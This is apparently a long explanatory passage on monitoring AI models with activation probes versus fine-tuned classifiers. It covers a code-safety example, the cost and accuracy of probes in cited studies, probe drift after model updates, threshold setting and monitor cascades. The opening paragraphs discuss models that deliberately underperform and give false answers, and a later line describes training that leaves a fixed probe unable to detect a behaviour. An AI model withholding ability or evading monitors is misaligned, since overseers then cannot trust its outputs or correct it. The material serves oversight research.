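A model might deliberately do badly at a task it can do well, for example because its training rewarded poor answers in certain contexts. The quirky models are a simple case, since they gave false answers in Bob's prompts even though a probe could read the correct ones.

For a yes-or-no question, the probe's answer may be all the supervisor needs. But training a probe leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so it can't make the model write the program or proof it is capable of writing. A probe could rank several attempts by quality, but this helps only if at least one is good.

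If a probe is much more accurate than the model's own answers, there is reason to suspect that the model is withholding something. The probe may instead have learned the task from its labels, so a control task would be a sensible check.

A developer has to change a model's weights or its prompt to change what it does. In 2026, Ryd and colleagues found that training on a weaker model's demonstrations can restore much of the performance that a model withholds, though less when the model can tell training from real use (reported in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*).

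## What the choice means for oversight

A linear probe gives an overseer a separate judgement about a model without changing the model. Full fine-tuning produces a new model, which can serve as a classifier, as a reward model for training other models, or as the deployed system. In 2023, Burns and colleagues hoped that weak supervision could eventually produce superhuman reward models and safety classifiers, which developers would then use to align superhuman systems.

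### Judging whether code is safe

Suppose a company uses a strong model to write programs, and its reviewers have labelled 20,000 of those programs as safe or unsafe to run. The reviewers, who are the weak supervisor, catch most ordinary mistakes, but they miss some subtle security holes and trust thoroughly commented code too much.

To train a probe, the company runs the model over the 20,000 programs, saves the activations from one layer and fits a linear classifier to the labels. When the model writes a new program, the probe computes a score from the activations in that run. The company can then block programs that score as unsafe or send them to a reviewer. The results of any earlier tests on the model still hold.

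With full fine-tuning, the company trains a copy of the model on the same labels. If it uses the copy as a classifier, the code-writing model again stays the same, but a second large model has to read every program. If it uses the copy as a reward model, reinforcement learning changes the code-writing model so that its programs score better. The company could also skip the classifier and fine-tune the code-writing model directly on programs that the reviewers approved. That may make the code safer, but it gives no warning when a particular program is unsafe.

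The reviewers' trust in comments does more harm when a reward model learns it than when a probe or classifier does. A probe or classifier that has learned it will pass some unsafe programs that have good comments. If a reward model has learned it, training also pushes the code-writing model towards adding comments, so unsafe programs with good comments become more common.

A probe's judgement is separate from the model's behaviour, but it depends on the model's activations. If the model doesn't represent a security hole at the chosen layer, the probe can't detect it. A classifier built from a different model might detect it, because that classifier computes its own representation of the program.

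### What each monitor costs

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report compute use in unusual detail in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Their probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, and they compared these probes with smaller models fully fine-tuned for the task. The probe in the table is an attention probe, which learns one vector to score each token and another to set how much each token counts.

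| Monitor | Size | Operations per token | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 16,384 numbers (about 66 KB) | About 16,000 | Up to 2 hours on one A100 GPU |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion weights (about 16 GB) | About 16 billion | About 2 hours on one H100 GPU |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion weights (about 24 GB) | About 24 billion | About 3 hours on one H100 GPU |

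The sizes in bytes assume four bytes per number in the probe and two per model weight. Based on these figures, the probe needs about a millionth as many operations as the fine-tuned 8B model.

That ratio holds only if the 70B model has already processed the text. To check code that another system had written, the company would have to run the 70B model just to obtain the activations. This would take about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as the fine-tuned 8B classifier uses.

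The training times are similar, partly because the fine-tuned models are much smaller than the probed one. For technical reasons, McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the 70B model. The probe's training time also excludes computing the activations, which they did on two H100s. Later probes can reuse the saved activations, so they take much less compute than the first.

An attention probe needs the activations for every token. If each of the company's 20,000 programs has 1,000 tokens, saving these activations takes about 330 GB at two bytes per number. A probe that reads only the average activation for each program needs a thousandth of that space. Either amount is cheap to store, since McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

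### Accuracy beside cost

The best probes in that study had an average AUC above 0.91 across six test datasets, better than the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and somewhat worse than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. McKenzie and colleagues warn that Gemma may have done badly because they tuned its settings too little. The probes fell further behind when the monitors were set to flag 1% of harmless inputs (a 1% false positive rate). At that setting, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

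OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing. People who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them, but a probe that copied GPT-4o's mistakes would still score well on this test. The experiment therefore shows how well a probe reproduces a capable labeller's judgement on new kinds of text, not whether it can outperform a weak labeller.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with several amounts of fine-tuning for training monitors to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. Claude models wrote the roughly 70,000 training prompts to fit a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so each prompt's label came from the instructions for writing it. The researchers measured detection at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

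Separately fine-tuned classifiers from the same model family added about 0.6%, 2%, 9% or 25% to the compute needed to run the main model. A linear probe that tracked a moving average of its score across the prompt performed better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this probe adds 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the model's architecture is confidential. A simpler probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest classifier, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt.

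Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the model's last layer while sharing all the earlier layers with the deployed model. This performed close to the 25% classifier and added about 4% compute in an illustrative estimate. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain. This suggests that a monitor can get much of the benefit of fine-tuning without a full second model or any change to the deployed one. Training the main model to do the monitoring would be more direct, but they decided against it because it might harm the model's other abilities, would complicate its training and make the monitor harder to patch.

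Google DeepMind's probes are the closest of these to everyday use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The longer conversations were partly synthetic.

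Kramár and colleagues' main error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had an error of 2.0%. The probe they selected had an error of 2.6% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it passes the activations through a small neural network before scoring them. A plain linear probe on average activations had an error of 6.2%. The error bars on all these comparisons are wide. The study didn't include a fine-tuned classifier, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by freezing the model.

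None of the three studies trained its monitors on labels from a deliberately weaker supervisor and then tested them against correct labels, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to weak-to-strong training. Their compute figures should, because a probe takes the same compute to run whoever labelled its training data.

### How long a result stays valid

A probe is fitted to one layer of one set of weights. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again. After quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests, compared with 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 54% after QLoRA.

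The effect depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes related to refusals. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had usually moved the information rather than erased it. Duan also tried repairing the probes without labels, by running the old and new models on the same inputs and fitting a map between their activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

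AUC can miss a more practical failure, because it doesn't measure performance at the specific threshold a monitor uses. Suppose the company sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of safe programs. If the scores of safe programs follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations and the threshold isn't changed, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the probe flags 15% of safe programs.

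Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can shift the false positive rate of a frozen probe with a fixed threshold. Across 18 cases drawn from 16 public model updates, the rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, yet the AUC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 cases. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target without new labels.

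Mapping the activations was less reliable for this purpose. With one of the two maps that Shire and Kim tried, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. This is consistent with Duan's result, because Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70, and AUC measures how well a probe ranks examples, regardless of the threshold. An overseer therefore needs to check both the ranking and the threshold.

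The company could refit the probe fairly easily. The reviewers' labels describe the programs, so they would still apply after a model update. The company could run the updated model over the same 20,000 programs and train a new probe without asking for more reviews. A more robust probe might need refitting less often. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes "anchored" probes, which held up better than standard ones when the researchers fine-tuned or quantised the underlying model.

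A separately fine-tuned classifier doesn't depend on the code-writing model's weights, so it gives the same score to the same program after that model is updated. It still needs a new check if the updated model starts writing different kinds of programs. If the fine-tuned model is the deployed system, any further training can change the behaviour that the overseer tested.

A monitor can fail on new kinds of input even when no weights change. The plain linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' tests missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks buried in very long ones. The probe they selected takes its score from the most suspicious stretch of text and missed only 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. Prompted classifiers can have the same weakness.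 Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller one, missed 55% of the long attacks.

Training a model against a probe can also weaken the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that the representation may shift until a fixed probe no longer detects the behaviour, even if a newly fitted one still would.

### Choosing settings without correct answers

Both procedures have settings that researchers often choose using correct labels, which a real overseer would lack. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) shows how much this matters. It tested methods for training on noisy labels from automatic sources. Every method produced a model more accurate than the noisy labels when the researchers used correct labels to choose between versions of the model, but barely any improvement when they used other noisy labels to choose. Fine-tuning a model directly on those correct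 labels did at least as well as the specialised methods.

Someone who trains a linear probe with a penalty on large weights mainly chooses the layer, how to combine activations across tokens, the strength of the penalty, and the threshold. If training converges, the result doesn't depend on the stopping time, learning rate or random seed. In full fine-tuning, all three affect the result, as do the batch size and the threshold. These settings can also interact. Cunningham and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on how many layers they retrained.

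A poor choice of settings can make a fine-tuned model perform much worse. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B with different numbers of small batches processed before each update of the weights. On one of their development datasets, the model's AUC was about 0.9 with 4 batches and below 0.7 with 128. They could see the difference because they had labels for that dataset.

Settings can matter for probes too. In the Gemini study, which used both linear and non-linear probes, the best alternative design had a weighted error 3.9 percentage points lower than the plain linear probe. Choosing the best of 100 random seeds typically reduced the error by only 0.3 points. Both comparisons used labelled data.

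An overseer with only weak labels can still choose a layer by cross-validation, which trains the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer this way, using the same kind of labels as in training. But cross-validation on weak labels can favour a probe that copies the supervisor's mistakes, and using weak labels to decide when to stop training has the same problem. EleutherAI, which used weak labels to decide when to stop training its student models, concluded that even when a model generalises in the desired way, confirming this requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

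A small trusted set could settle some of these choices. Suppose the company pays security specialists to examine 200 programs very carefully. If a monitor is right on 80% of them, the standard error of that estimate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or about 3 percentage points. This is enough to notice that a monitor has failed badly, but not to choose between two that are nearly as good as each other.

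The company can compare the two monitors more precisely by choosing which programs the specialists examine. When the monitors give the same answer on a program, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect which is more accurate. The company can find these disagreements without correct labels. If the monitors disagree on 10% of programs, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 disagreements, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.2 points. If the specialists instead examine 200 programs on which the monitors disagree, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points.

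Probes take little compute to train, so the company could easily train 400, one for each combination of 80 layers and five penalties. Picking the best one on the trusted set would then risk overstating its accuracy. If all 400 were 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best would appear to be about 88% accurate on that set. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real exaggeration would be smaller, but the company should still keep some trusted labels for a final test. Fine-tuning involves more choices, but few overseers could afford 400 runs, so the risk is likely to be smaller there.

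Setting a threshold takes more examples, but they are easier to collect. With 200 safe programs, a false positive rate of 1% would produce only about two false alarms, so chance could easily halve or double the measured rate. With 1,000, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The company needs only programs that it knows to be safe, and it may already have many that have run for years without trouble, although old programs may not resemble new ones.

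More trusted labels also leave less money for ordinary reviews. In one comparison, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* prices a weak label at a tenth of a high-quality one, so the 200 trusted labels would cost as much as 2,000 weak ones. Spending some of the budget on trusted labels still seems sensible, since more ordinary reviews would have the same blind spots. The harder problem is that even specialists may be unable to judge the most complicated programs, and the layer that works best on programs they can check may not work best on the rest.

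### Checking a model and changing it

Probes have strong practical advantages for checking a model. They need so little compute that they can run on every output, and an overseer can add, test or remove one without affecting the model. They can also learn from little data. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably with just 32 examples from the deployment setting, and with more examples the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples, so it is unclear whether the probes or the fine-tuned models would have benefited more.

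One reason to fine-tune is that linear probes do some tasks poorly. OpenAI's fine-tuned models outperformed its probes by ten points, for example. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes that complex tasks, such as outlining tumours precisely or detecting rare diseases, often require fine-tuning some or all of the model. It also warns that a probe's success on tidy benchmarks may make a frozen representation look more robust than it is. Another reason is that only changing the model can make it write safer code or use an ability it has been withholding.

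The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because changing a model's behaviour and checking whether its next program is safe are separate tasks. A probe can't do the first, but either method can be used for the second, and the disagreement is over which makes the better monitor. If a missed attack would do serious harm and the overseer can use more computation, the results from Anthropic support retraining at least one layer. A probe is more attractive when the overseer would otherwise leave most outputs unchecked.

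Many systems don't need to choose. In a cascade, a probe reads everything and a more expensive classifier reads only what the probe finds suspicious. If the probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model, the classifier would add 25%, and the probe passes on a tenth of the programs, the total is

0.1% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.6%

However, the classifier cannot catch unsafe programs that the probe misses. If the probe sends 95% of unsafe programs to the classifier and the classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The probe should therefore have a low threshold, since a false alarm at this stage only uses some computation.

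Cascades have worked well in tests. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately fine-tuned classifier. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of a similar cascade without probes, and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. Anthropic puts the system's total added cost at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for an earlier system that used only separate classifiers.

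Combining a probe with a fine-tuned model works best when they make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the probe's score with the fine-tuned model's often beat using either alone, even when the fine-tuned model was weaker than the probe. But both were trained and scored on GPT-4o's labels, so the test could not reveal mistakes that both had learned from GPT-4o. The company's probe and classifier could likewise both pick up the reviewers' trust in comments. Trusted labels would be especially useful on programs that both monitors pass but that differ from the ones the reviewers know well.

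If the company also wants to change how the model writes code, it should fine-tune the model first and fit the probe afterwards. It should keep the probe's scores out of the fine-tuning so that the probe remains a separate check on the result.
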